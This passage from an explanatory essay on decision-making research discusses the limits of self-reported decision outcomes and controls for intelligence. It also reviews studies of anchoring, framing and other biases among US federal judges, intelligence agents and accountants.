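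The DOI relies on people's own reports, which could distort its results in either direction. Careful people may remember their mistakes better and admit to more of them, which would hide some of their advantage. People who like to think of themselves as sensible may leave mistakes out. This second problem is more serious for questionnaires on personality and decision styles, because the same self-image can shape answers to both the questionnaire and the DOI. This may be part of the reason that decision styles together explained more of the differences in outcomes in the 2007 study than either intelligence or the decision tasks did.

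Researchers who study rational thinking have usually tried to control for intelligence, but with imperfect tests. Dawson controlled more thoroughly for other causes but had no measure of rational thinking, so IQ might have part of its effect through habits such as checking one's first guess. A fairer comparison would use a full IQ test and a reliable set of bias tasks to predict the same recorded outcomes, such as debts or investment returns. Geisler and Allwood (2015), in *Competence and Quality in Real-Life Decision Making*, add that researchers should measure social skills and people's approach to time, which also affect how well professionals' decisions turn out.

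### Judges and intelligence officers

Studies of experts show whether biases persist in people who make important decisions for a living. In 2001 Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich gave written cases to 167 US federal magistrate judges. In one, the judges had to decide how much compensation to award a man who could not walk after a truck hit him. Half of them first ruled on a request to dismiss the case on the grounds that it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court, though the injuries were plainly worth far more. Judges who ruled on the request awarded $882,000 on average, and the others awarded $1,249,000.

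The random assignment makes this good evidence of anchoring among judges. The judges also showed framing effects, hindsight bias and neglect of base rates, and they overestimated their own abilities, though they were somewhat less prone to framing and base-rate neglect than other groups of experts. The cases were hypothetical, and in a real trial lawyers for both sides would have argued about the figure.

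In 2014 Valerie Reyna and colleagues compared 36 US intelligence agents with college students and other adults on 30 problems like the disease problem. The agents showed larger framing effects than the students and were more confident in their choices. Reyna's fuzzy-trace theory predicts this, because experience should lead people to rely more on the gist of a problem. But the group of agents was very small, and a later study of 259 accountants by Reyna, Roue and colleagues, *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased* (2025), found framing effects almost the same size as those of students.

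Neither the judges nor the agents took an IQ test, so the studies cannot show how bias varies with intelligence among experts. But judges have passed demanding exams and are probably well above average in ability, so a lack of intelligence is unlikely to explain their $367,000 anchoring effect.
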